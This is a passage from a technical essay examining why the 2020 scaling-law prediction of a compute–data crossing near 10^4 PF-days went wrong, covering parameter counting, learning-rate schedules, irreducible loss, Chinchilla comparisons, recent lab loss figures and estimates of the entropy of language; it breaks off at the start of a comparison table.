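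Both problems matter less as models get larger. For a model with a trillion parameters, the output layer uses a negligible share of the compute, and 1.6 billion tokens is a very short warmup. The two problems distorted the 2020 results for small models, and the extrapolation extended that distortion to 10^4 PF-days, where neither problem would have mattered.

The compute curve was more accurate. The long warmup and oversized batches raised the losses of small models, while omitting the output layer from the count understated their compute. Porian and colleagues found that these errors nearly cancelled, so their first and last curves of loss against compute almost coincided. The 2020 study could therefore measure the best loss at each budget fairly well while misjudging how to reach it.

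### How much blame goes to counting?

Two independent papers, one by Pearce and Song and the other by Porian and colleagues, reject learning-rate decay as the main cause. Porian and colleagues concede that "learning rate schedule" could include the warmup, in which case Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right. But they think Hoffmann and colleagues meant the decay, because the supporting experiment in the Chinchilla paper changed only the decay and later researchers read the phrase that way.

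The two groups differ on how much of the gap counting explains. In the simulation by Pearce and Song, counting produces the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73, and slightly more, without any warmup problem. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, it accounts for about 0.15 of a total gap of 0.35, and the warmup accounts for another 0.10. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to reproduce the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began with the raw value of 0.88.

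The range of model sizes probably matters too. The simulation went down to 790 non-embedding parameters, but the smallest model in the experiments had 330,000, so the way parameters were counted could distort the results less. The corrections also interact, because each one changes which runs look best. Applying them in a different order could change how much of the discrepancy is attributed to each. Pearce and Song describe the two papers as complementary and their own explanation as the "first-order" one.

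They also count different parameters. Pearce and Song recommend including all the embeddings, partly because they encode useful facts about language. Porian and colleagues include the output layer but not the input embeddings, since looking up a token's embedding takes almost no computation.

Later work hasn't settled how much each explanation accounts for, partly because nobody outside OpenAI can refit the original results. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw data from 2020 are not public and instead uses 238 data points from the experiments of Porian and colleagues. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys scaling exponents and repeats Porian and colleagues' explanation, but doesn't test it against the alternative.

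Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, repeated the Chinchilla analysis with different definitions of model size and found that the choice barely affected the results. They then deliberately altered the parameter counts in four ways. Additive and systematic errors had the largest effect and could make the best number of tokens per parameter rise or fall with compute instead of staying level. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this kind of error, so it could easily have affected the small 2020 models while hardly affecting the larger Chinchilla ones, which is consistent with both explanations.

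Whether counting caused all of the error or half of it matters little for the crossing, because the data growth exponent of 0.27 described small models under particular training conditions. There was no good reason to extend it by nearly three orders of magnitude.

### The missing constant

The 2020 formulas also had no irreducible loss, E. Suppose the true compute curve is

L = E + k × C^−γ,

where k is a constant. On a logarithmic plot of total loss, the slope at any point is then

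apparent exponent = γ × (L − E) / L.

With the original Chinchilla values of γ = 0.155 and E = 1.69, the exponent at a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.155 × 0.81/2.5, or 0.050, the same as the 2020 exponent. The 2020 compute curve reaches that loss at about 3 PF-days, near the top of the experiments' compute range. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different text and tokenizers, but it shows that exponents of 0.155 and 0.050 can describe the same curve.

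The apparent exponent falls along the curve, from about 0.09 at a loss of 4 nats to 0.07 at 3 nats and 0.02 at 2 nats, yet Kaplan and colleagues saw a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Pearce and Song found that the uncounted embeddings help to explain this too. Leaving them out understates the compute used by small models, which moves their points to the left and flattens the steep early part of the curve. In the simulated data, a plain power law fits well when compute excludes embeddings, but a power law with a constant fits better when compute includes them. Fitting a plain power law to the simulated small-scale results gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before correcting for batch size.

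Experiments by Porian and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. After tuning, the best losses followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 value. They tested this fit by training a 901-million-parameter model with almost 1 PF-day of compute, more than any run used in the fit. Its loss of 2.94 nats fell on the predicted trend.

The blog post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives both formulas in terms of total operations. Between 0.1 and 100 PF-days, they agree to within about 2.5%. At 10^4 PF-days, the 2020 formula predicts a loss more than 0.2 nats lower. Its straight line was a good local approximation, but it predicted far too low a loss at the scale of the crossing.

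However, the missing constant didn't cause the crossing. The data curve needs a constant too, and adding one changes its slope in the same way. At 2.5 nats, the Chinchilla data exponent of 0.285 becomes an apparent exponent of 0.092, close to the 0.095 measured in 2020. The same calculation is less accurate for model size, giving 0.11 instead of 0.076, although counting the embeddings would close some of that gap.

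The ratio of the compute exponent to the data exponent is therefore almost the same in both studies, at 0.53 for the 2020 curves and 0.54 for the Chinchilla law. Under a Chinchilla-type joint law, data in the best allocation grows as compute raised to this ratio. On this reading, the 2020 loss curves already implied roughly equal growth in data and model size, which is inconsistent with the measured data growth exponent of 0.27.

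The contradiction would remain if one added the constants but kept the 2020 plan. With the original Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss on the compute curve is 1.84 times that on the data curve at 1 PF-day. If the plan's data then grows as C^0.27, the curves meet at about 2,500 PF-days, or about 8,000 with the corrected constants. The loss at the crossing would be a little under 2 nats instead of 1.7.

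In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a random string of tokens to every passage. This would raise all the losses by the same amount, because no model can predict random text. They noted that the loss at the crossing would be higher, but the crossing would still occur at the same amount of compute.

### Was the data curve too steep?

The schedule problem may have affected L(D) as well. In an online discussion of the Chinchilla paper, one commenter pointed out that early stopping comes sooner on a smaller dataset. Runs on small datasets would have ended while the learning rate was still high, inflating their losses, whereas runs on large datasets lasted long enough for the rate to fall. This would make L(D) look too steep, because part of the improvement attributed to more data would have come from learning-rate decay.

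The early-stopping formula supports the premise, assuming that these runs used the standard schedule. The formula gives a lower bound on the number of updates before stopping. For the model used for L(D), the bound on the smallest dataset is about 1,500 updates, which is within the 3,000-update warmup, though the real run probably lasted longer. On the full dataset, the bound is beyond the end of the 250,000-update schedule.

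In tests by Porian and colleagues, models with 108 million parameters trained on about 2.1 billion tokens reached a loss of about 3.53 nats with a constant learning rate and 3.44 with a cosine decay. The batch sizes also differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the constant rate raised the loss by around 2.5%. If the loss on the smallest dataset was too high by that much and the loss on the largest was right, the data exponent should have been about 0.091 instead of 0.095.

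Correcting the fitted data curve would make it shallower and bring the crossing closer. The original fit was most accurate at the large end, near 23 billion tokens. A shallower line through that point gives a higher best possible loss for all larger datasets than Kaplan and colleagues estimated, so the compute curve would reach that limit with less compute. Under the 2020 plan, the crossing would move from about 11,000 PF-days to 8,000.

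The compute curve has the same problem because it came from readings taken before the decay. Lowering it by 2.5% as well would bring the crossing down to about 3,000 PF-days. The crossing would move back towards higher compute if the missing decay also raised the losses on the largest datasets, or if a better training recipe could have lowered the whole data curve.

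## Did the loss curve bend when training passed the predicted scale?

Nobody has published a measurement of loss against compute that bends at 10^4 PF-days. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from runs far below that scale, and the losses of later models have kept falling. But developers stopped following the 2020 plan at almost exactly the scale where it was supposed to fail, so nobody has properly tested its prediction for larger budgets. Megatron-Turing NLG, the one large model that came close to following the plan up to the crossing, would by calculation have gained very little from being larger.

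### The runs on either side of the crossing

The table compares well-known training runs with C*, the published crossing at 10^4 PF-days. Compute is 6ND, except for Gopher, GPT-4 and the Claude models. GPT-4's figure, about 2 × 10^25 operations, is an outside estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (PF-days) | Multiple of C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
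| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,600 | 0.36 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 6,700 | 0.67 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6,800 | 0.68 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 9,900 | 0.99 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 29,000 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 240,000 | about 24 |
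| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 440,000 | 44 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | undisclosed | below 1.2 million | below 116 |

The last row comes from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions, so next-token training alone took less. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, according to a reply to that post, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

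Below the crossing, the large models roughly match the 2020 plan. For Megatron-Turing's compute, the plan's optimum is roughly 650 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, assuming training at the critical batch size. Microsoft and Nvidia used 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. Habit may explain the match as much as the plan does, since Hoffmann and colleagues noted that most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

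Models trained above the crossing no longer followed the plan. Under the plan, PaLM would have had 1.4 trillion parameters and been trained on 270 billion tokens, but Google used nearly three times that much text. With Llama 3.1's compute, the plan would have produced a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on about 550 billion tokens. Meta trained a model one twenty-fifth that size on 28 times as much text. It chose this split by extrapolating from its own small runs, which gave a data growth exponent of about 0.53.

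There is decent evidence on whether the best achievable loss bends near C* when developers are free to choose the allocation. Whether the loss bends for a developer who sticks to the old plan is a separate question, and the only data point on it is right at the crossing.

### Forecasts from below

GPT-3 was the first big test of the compute curve. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with small deviations. At GPT-3's budget, the original 2020 law gives 1.76 nats and the trend fitted to the GPT-3 runs gives 1.73, a difference of under 2%. This supports the original law, but only up to about a third of C*.

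GPT-4 is more informative because its training run started from forecasts made on the near side of the crossing. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a fit of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c,

with b negative and c a constant that the loss approaches at very high compute. OpenAI fitted it to models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it, and tested it on code from its own codebase that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed on the curve.

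If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is about right, the largest run in the fit used around 24 PF-days, not much more than the largest runs in the 2020 study. The forecast extrapolated from there across four orders of magnitude of compute, a range that includes C*. If the best loss had departed from its trend within that range, a formula fitted to the smaller runs should have mispredicted GPT-4's loss.

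The forecast didn't confirm the straight line of 2020, because its constant c already makes the curve flatten on a logarithmic plot. The fitted constant could also mask a gentle bend. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much text it trained on, so the result can't be tied to a particular allocation. It shows that some recipe, probably a well-chosen one, passed 10^4 PF-days with no unexpected change in loss, but the old plan might have done worse.

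### Losses without a compute axis

For more than three years after GPT-4, there was little public evidence on this question. The GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, compute and dataset, and other leading labs became similarly guarded. Kaplan remarks that labs rarely share loss data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that publishing OpenAI's figures took some thought because competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

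In November 2026, Pachocki posted the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, after next-token training and before reinforcement learning. All were scored on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads the chart as starting at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, gives later values of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

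None of these numbers can be compared with the 1.7 nats of the 2020 crossing, because code is much easier to predict than web text. But the loss fell by about 20% from GPT-4 to the newest internal model, which reduces the uncertainty about each token from roughly 2.5 equally likely options to 2.1. GPT-4 was already well past C* by the outside estimate. If Transformers reached their best possible performance at the crossing, that improvement is hard to explain, at least on code.

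Part of the chart looks like a plateau. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone looking at the chart in late 2025 could have taken the flat stretch for the slowdown predicted in 2020.

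A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI wasn't scaling up. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, it was widely understood that the company had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and the sharp drop in 2026 is consistent with OpenAI fixing those problems, applying two years of accumulated research and then using compute it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation to beat, without claiming it is certain. If it is roughly right, the loss plateaued because OpenAI wasn't increasing its pretraining compute, and the plateau has nothing to do with the shape of the loss curve.

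*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that the test sample is small and that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well, so a real improvement could look like a flat line. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape might be an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

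Two weeks later Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own series. The values listed by 机器之心 fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. An unreleased model from November is at 0.225. This scale isn't comparable with OpenAI's. The series also has a flat stretch, with three successive Sonnet models at 0.279, before the decline resumes. The news report describes the curve as turning steeply downward in 2026, though about half of the fall since April comes from the unreleased model.

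Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation of the title, which is fair as a statement about progress over time. But a scaling law relates loss to compute, so looking for a bend at C* would require the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which Raschka also wished for. With dates on that axis instead, a fast year could reflect bigger runs, better methods or cleaner data.

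Better methods seriously complicate the answer, because Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. The 2020 compute curve describes one recipe, with a fixed architecture, optimizer and type of text. A better recipe gives a lower curve. A lab's published losses could therefore fall steadily because it keeps adopting better recipes, even if each recipe's curve has flattened. The 2026 series makes a hard ceiling look very unlikely, but it would look much the same whether or not a fixed recipe slows down after 10^4 PF-days.

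The progress in model capabilities over those years is also weak evidence of whether the loss curve bent. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's is 0.902, but on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that difference.

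### The model that landed on the crossing

Megatron-Turing NLG is the nearest thing to an experiment on the old allocation, since its compute is within 1% of C*. If Henighan and colleagues' merging hypothesis was right, it should already be close to the lowest loss possible on its text.

The Chinchilla joint law can estimate how close a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens, comes to the loss of an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens. With the original unrounded constants, the parameter term is 0.043 nats, the data term is 0.227 and the irreducible loss is 1.693. These add up to a predicted loss of 1.96, compared with 1.92 for the infinitely large model. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the two losses are 1.99 and 1.95.

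Here are the same calculations for the other models with known sizes. Every number is the formula's prediction for a model of that size trained on DeepMind's text, not a measured loss.

| Model | Loss (original) | Data limit (original) | Loss (refit) | Data limit (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Gopher | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
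| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| PaLM | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

By this estimate, making Megatron-Turing infinitely large would have lowered its loss by only 0.04 nats, or 2%. That gap is a bit misleading on its own, because Llama 3.1 has almost the same one. Both models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so their parameter terms are small. Unlimited text would have helped Megatron-Turing more than Llama 3.1, lowering its loss by 0.14 to 0.23 nats. Lack of parameters accounts for 16% to 23% of Megatron-Turing's reducible loss, depending on the constants, compared with about half for a compute-optimal model.

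Megatron-Turing used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. The 2020 compute curve predicts that this would lower the loss by 5%, or about 0.09 nats, but the Chinchilla law predicts an improvement of only 0.013 nats. Under that law, the extra parameters lower the loss by about 0.02 nats, and training on 10% fewer tokens cancels part of that gain. If the Chinchilla law is roughly right, the builders of very large models in 2021 had reached sharply diminishing returns at about the compute Kaplan and colleagues had predicted, because they had tripled the model size without adding data.

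The benchmark scores that Hoffmann and colleagues compiled for these models are consistent with this. On LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2%, Megatron-Turing 76.6% and Chinchilla 77.4%. Megatron-Turing also beat GPT-3 by one to three points on three tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande), and by much more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Chinchilla, with about two-thirds of Megatron-Turing's compute, beat it on all of these benchmarks except PIQA. The developers trained on different text and sometimes used different prompts, so I wouldn't rely much on any single score.

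The calculation uses the Chinchilla law where it is least reliable. Megatron-Turing is 33 times larger than the biggest model in the fit, and it had about half a token of text per parameter, not far above the outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded. As a rough check, the 2020 joint law from Kaplan and colleagues also puts the model close to its data limit. It predicts a loss of 1.61 nats against a limit of 1.54, a gap of about 4%, compared with 2% under the Chinchilla law.

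That is where the merging hypothesis expected it to be, but this calculation can't test the reason behind the hypothesis, which is that very large models learn nearly everything on the first pass. The Chinchilla data limit already assumes a single pass, so a model far too big for its dataset can come close to the limit even if a second pass would have taught it much more. The formula also has no sudden change at C*. The gap shrinks smoothly from 0.06 nats for GPT-3 to 0.05 for Gopher and 0.04 for Megatron-Turing.

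### The curve in Chinchilla's appendix

The only claimed observation of the bend is in an appendix to the Chinchilla paper, where Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the frontier of lowest loss at each compute budget was slightly curved. They split the points along the frontier into thirds and fitted a straight line to each. The lines differed, so a forecast based on very small models would differ from one based on larger models. They left the curvature out of their scaling laws and did not explain it.

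Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found the merging hypothesis persuasive in 2020, suspected that this was the switch from the compute curve to the slower data curve. The blogger reasoned that extra parameters make a model's loss approach its final value faster and also lower that value. As models grow, the first benefit fades because the learning curves settle into a fixed shape and stop getting steeper. Only the second remains, so the returns to compute drop.

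One problem is that the curvature appears well below C*. Even a run combining the study's largest model with its largest number of tokens would have taken only 560 PF-days, 1/18 of C*. The frontier points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale covering at least three orders of magnitude, so the last third of them begins at least ten times lower still.

A bend below the predicted scale could still reflect the crossing. The predicted location was never precise, and one reading of the 2020 constants puts it as low as 750 PF-days. A gradual transition between the two curves could also begin well before they cross. The stronger objection is that a similar loss curve would appear even without a crossing.

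The simplest rival is the irreducible loss, which bends any plot of total loss on logarithmic axes. With the original Chinchilla constants, the slope along the compute-optimal path changes like this:

| Compute (PF-days) | Loss (nats) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.48 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 2.12 | 0.031 |

The slope falls by more than half within the range of the experiments, without any switch between laws. This is partly circular, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constant from these same curved results. Over a few orders of magnitude, a curve approaching a floor can look nearly identical to one changing to a shallower slope. The two diverge at larger scale, where the successful GPT-4 forecast used a formula with a constant.

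The proposed mechanism is also hard to apply to this frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues picked the best run at every compute budget, so data and model size grew together. In Videau and colleagues' coupled law, larger models do gain more from each token, which is the first of nostalgebraist's two benefits. But this benefit fades only when the parameter term becomes small beside the data term, which never happens along the compute-optimal path. The switch requires a developer to enlarge the model without adding enough data, as Microsoft and Nvidia did with Megatron-Turing.

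In the main text, Hoffmann and colleagues cite the same appendix for a second curve, in which the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets than a power law would predict. An irreducible loss can't produce this, since adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. But nostalgebraist's reading does predict it, because if extra parameters stop speeding up learning, the best use of compute should shift towards training on more text.

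But this observation has ordinary explanations too. The first Chinchilla method used models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and it estimates that a model of that size is optimal at 142 PF-days. If the frontier extends past that point, the best model would be larger than any in the grid, and the apparent optimum would flatten out at the largest size tested. Tuning could also matter. DeepMind set peak learning rates by model size, from 2 × 10^-4 for the smallest to 1.25 × 10^-4 for the largest, and any setting that suited the large models slightly less would make them look less compute-efficient. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each size, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changed on one of their datasets, though their compute budgets were smaller.

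Hoffmann and colleagues also used the curvature to explain why their third method recommended a smaller model for Gopher's compute budget than the other two did. They reasoned that the third method's fit gave more weight to the high-compute runs, where the best models were smaller than the trend predicted. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues removes most of that discrepancy without any curvature, so the discrepancy came largely from a numerical error in the original fit.

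## Is the loss at the crossing the entropy of language?

The loss at the crossing is probably not the entropy of language. When a model runs short of text, its loss can still be well above the entropy, because more text would lower it further. The loss at the crossing, about 1.7 nats per token, is close to the 1.69 nats that the Chinchilla study later fitted as the entropy of its own text. But the two numbers are for different text, split into tokens differently, and both are extrapolations. Newer work suggests that the entropy of web text is lower than 1.7 nats per token. Useful progress might continue even after the loss reaches the entropy, because image models kept getting better at classification after their loss had nearly stopped falling.

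### What the conjecture claims

The entropy of a text source is the loss of an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of every possible next token. Suppose that after some passage the next word is "rain" three times in four and "snow" otherwise. The ideal predictor's average loss there is 0.56 nats, and no predictor can do better. A model that rates the two words equally likely has an average loss of 0.69 nats. The extra 0.13 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In general, as Henighan and colleagues set out,

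loss = entropy + divergence.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. A model's average loss is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the text.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models at the crossing have extracted all the reliable information in text. If they are right, the models' divergence from the true distribution of text is close to zero, and L* roughly equals the entropy per token. Nine months later, even with GPT-3's results, Henighan and colleagues wrote that they still could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

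It is hard to tell from a model's confidence how much divergence is left. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that always assigns each word its overall frequency. It is perfectly calibrated, since words it rates at 1% turn up 1% of the time, but it ignores the information in the context. So a model whose average uncertainty matches its actual loss may still have a loss far above the entropy of language.

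### Short of text, or out of information?

The conjecture conflates the case where a larger model would learn nothing more from the text a lab has with the case where there is nothing more to learn about language from any amount of text.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, analyse a case simple enough to separate them. They generate sequences by walking at random around a network of linked points, so the next "token" depends only on the current one, and anyone who knows the network can calculate the entropy exactly. The obvious way to learn such a sequence is to count how often each token follows each other token. The expected loss of this method is

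L = E + B/D + smaller terms,

where E is the entropy and B depends on the size of the vocabulary. The table of counts is already as big as the task requires, so enlarging it would achieve nothing. Its loss is still above E for any finite amount of data.

Language models are more complicated, but the same distinction applies. Barkeshli and colleagues hold the dataset fixed, make the model larger, and fit the loss with a constant that depends on the size of the dataset. That constant is the best loss available from that much text. Even if the compute curve did flatten at L*, L* could be a constant of this kind, which a larger dataset would lower. By the Chinchilla law, for example, Megatron-Turing NLG's loss was still 0.18 to 0.27 nats above the fitted entropy, mostly because the model was trained on too little text.

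"Reliable information" could mean only the information in the trillion or so tokens at the crossing. On that reading, the conjecture is much more plausible and is close to the merging hypothesis. But L* would then be a property of a dataset of a certain size rather than an estimate of the entropy of language.

### Adding noise to the text

Kaplan and colleagues imagined appending random tokens to every passage. They argued that this noise would raise every loss equally and leave the crossing at the same compute. If each random token adds 10.8 nats, appending about 95 to a 1,024-token passage would add 1 nat per token of real text.

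Raising both curves by the same amount doesn't change where they meet, but it can change where straight lines fitted to the noisy losses on logarithmic axes meet. Adding a constant to a power law makes it look shallower on those axes, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving the constant out of a fit can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its true value.

The table shows how much this matters for the 2020 curves. Both curves are shifted by a constant, a new power law is fitted to each at 1 PF-day, and the fitted lines are extended until they meet. The values are calculated from the published constants, using the appendix formula for tokens.

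| Change to every loss | Crossing (PF-days) | Loss at the crossing, with the change undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat removed | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.61 |
| none | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.67 |
| 1 nat added | 4.6 × 10^3 | 1.69 |
| 2 nats added | 3.1 × 10^3 | 1.70 |

The loss at the crossing hardly changes, which supports the thought experiment, but the compute at the crossing falls by more than half when the text gains 1 nat of pure noise. Real text already contains something like noise, such as typing errors, phone numbers and the names of strangers, and nobody knew how much it contributed to the 2020 losses. If it came to 1 nat per token, the first row would be the better forecast.

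The crossing has a stable, meaningful location only if one first subtracts the unpredictable part of the loss and fits the curves to the reducible loss that remains. But this correction also rules out the conjecture that L* is the entropy. A power law in the reducible loss approaches zero without reaching it, so two such curves with the same floor can only cross above that floor. With the Chinchilla constants and the amount of data in the 2020 plan, they cross 0.14 to 0.26 nats above the entropy, depending on which version of the constants one uses.

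### How much does the match with 1.69 prove?

Two years after the conjecture, a different lab using a different method estimated the Chinchilla constant E at 1.69 nats per token, nearly the same as the predicted loss at the crossing. This agreement appears to support the conjecture but may not confirm it.

L* is too imprecise for a match to two digits to mean much, since reasonable readings of the 2020 constants put it anywhere from 1.26 to 1.91 nats. The estimate of E has also changed. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it as 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and found the difference from the original value highly significant. An L* of exactly 1.7 would be about four standard errors below the refitted value.

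The units don't match either, because a token is a different amount of text in each tokenizer. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the tokenizers of four models averaged between 4.65 and 4.79 characters per token on the same web text, and between 3.59 and 3.93 on a collection of poetry. Even the 3% difference on web text corresponds to 0.05 nats at a loss of 1.7.

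The choice of text matters more. Unlike WebText2, DeepMind's mix was 30% books and also included news, Wikipedia and computer code. In the table by Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's losses range from 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code to 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. (A byte is one character in plain English text.) The loss is 0.48 on legal text and 0.65 on OpenWebText2, an open collection of pages linked from Reddit. Judging by this one model, some kinds of text are more than three times as hard to predict as others, and E describes one particular blend of them.

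Both estimates of E are also extrapolations. Besiroglu and colleagues read the Chinchilla losses from a colour scale that runs from 2 to 5 nats, and both estimates are below that range. Under the refitted law, a compute-optimal model would need about 3 × 10^10 PF-days to get within 0.01 nats of E. With the original constants, it would need about a hundred times more. Llama 3.1, one of the largest training runs with published details, used 440,000 PF-days.

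A formula can fit the available data very well without reliably predicting a floor that far beyond them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure doesn't always find the best fit. But in a synthetic example, the forecasts from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

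The estimate of irreducible loss also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two laws to the same models of computer code. The Chinchilla form gives a substantial irreducible loss, while a more flexible form called Farseer gives one close to zero. Videau and colleagues saw something similar when they let the exponent k in their coupled law vary.

In one case where the true entropy is known, the fitted constant doesn't match it. Henighan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and scored only the answers. Each question has one right answer, so the entropy is zero. On test problems harder than any in training, however, the fit to model size levels off at 0.28 nats per token and the fit to compute at 0.14. The extra difficulty probably explains some of the gap, but the result shows that a fitted constant can include whatever this kind of model, trained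 this way, fails to learn.

### Bits per character

Converting to bits per character removes the tokenizer from the comparison. One nat is 1.44 bits, so 1.7 nats is 2.45 bits per token. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in WebText2, which makes L* about 0.57 bits per character. The estimates for L* range from 0.42 to 0.64 bits per character.

The classic estimate of the entropy of printed English comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 had people guess the next letter of a passage. For readers who had seen the preceding 100 letters, he put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as roughly 1 bit, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. L* is slightly below Shannon's lower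 limit.

This isn't a contradiction, because Shannon's readers saw much less text. A passage of 1,024 tokens, the context length in the 2020 study, is about 4,400 characters. Shannon thought the entropy stopped falling after about 100 characters of context, but in 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a steady decline, roughly as one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero.

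Scheibner and colleagues tested this with language models, averaging the loss on tens of thousands of long web documents. At 100 characters of context, the loss was within Shannon's bounds. At around 10,000 characters it was still falling, although much more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss seemed to level off. If the loss on web text has a lower limit, their curves suggest that it is under half a bit per character.

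Their curves come from models, but there is some evidence that changes with context length reflect the text rather than how the models work. In the experiments in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), different kinds of model converged on the same decline with context length as they trained on more text.

Even a perfect model would have a higher loss with a 1,024-token window than with a whole book, because it would have less context. Kaplan and colleagues averaged their loss over every position in the window, including the opening tokens, where the model has almost no context. At best, then, L* could estimate the entropy of text when context is limited to a window of that size.

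*Scaling Laws for Code* goes further, arguing that a long enough stretch of code usually appears only once in a dataset, so it has only one possible continuation and the measured entropy is zero. I don't find this convincing as a claim about language, because a passage can be unique in an archive and still leave a reader who has never seen it unsure what comes next.

Other recent figures come from different methods. Zhong and colleagues scored 925 short stories from Reddit with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and got 2.56 nats per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at their rate of 3 to 4 characters per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.77 bits for prose from the older books in Project Gutenberg, using a statistical method without a language model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48, to compare 77 public models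 on web pages from August 2026.

| Source | Text | Bits per character | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | printed English, 27 symbols | about 1 | human guesses, 100 letters of context |
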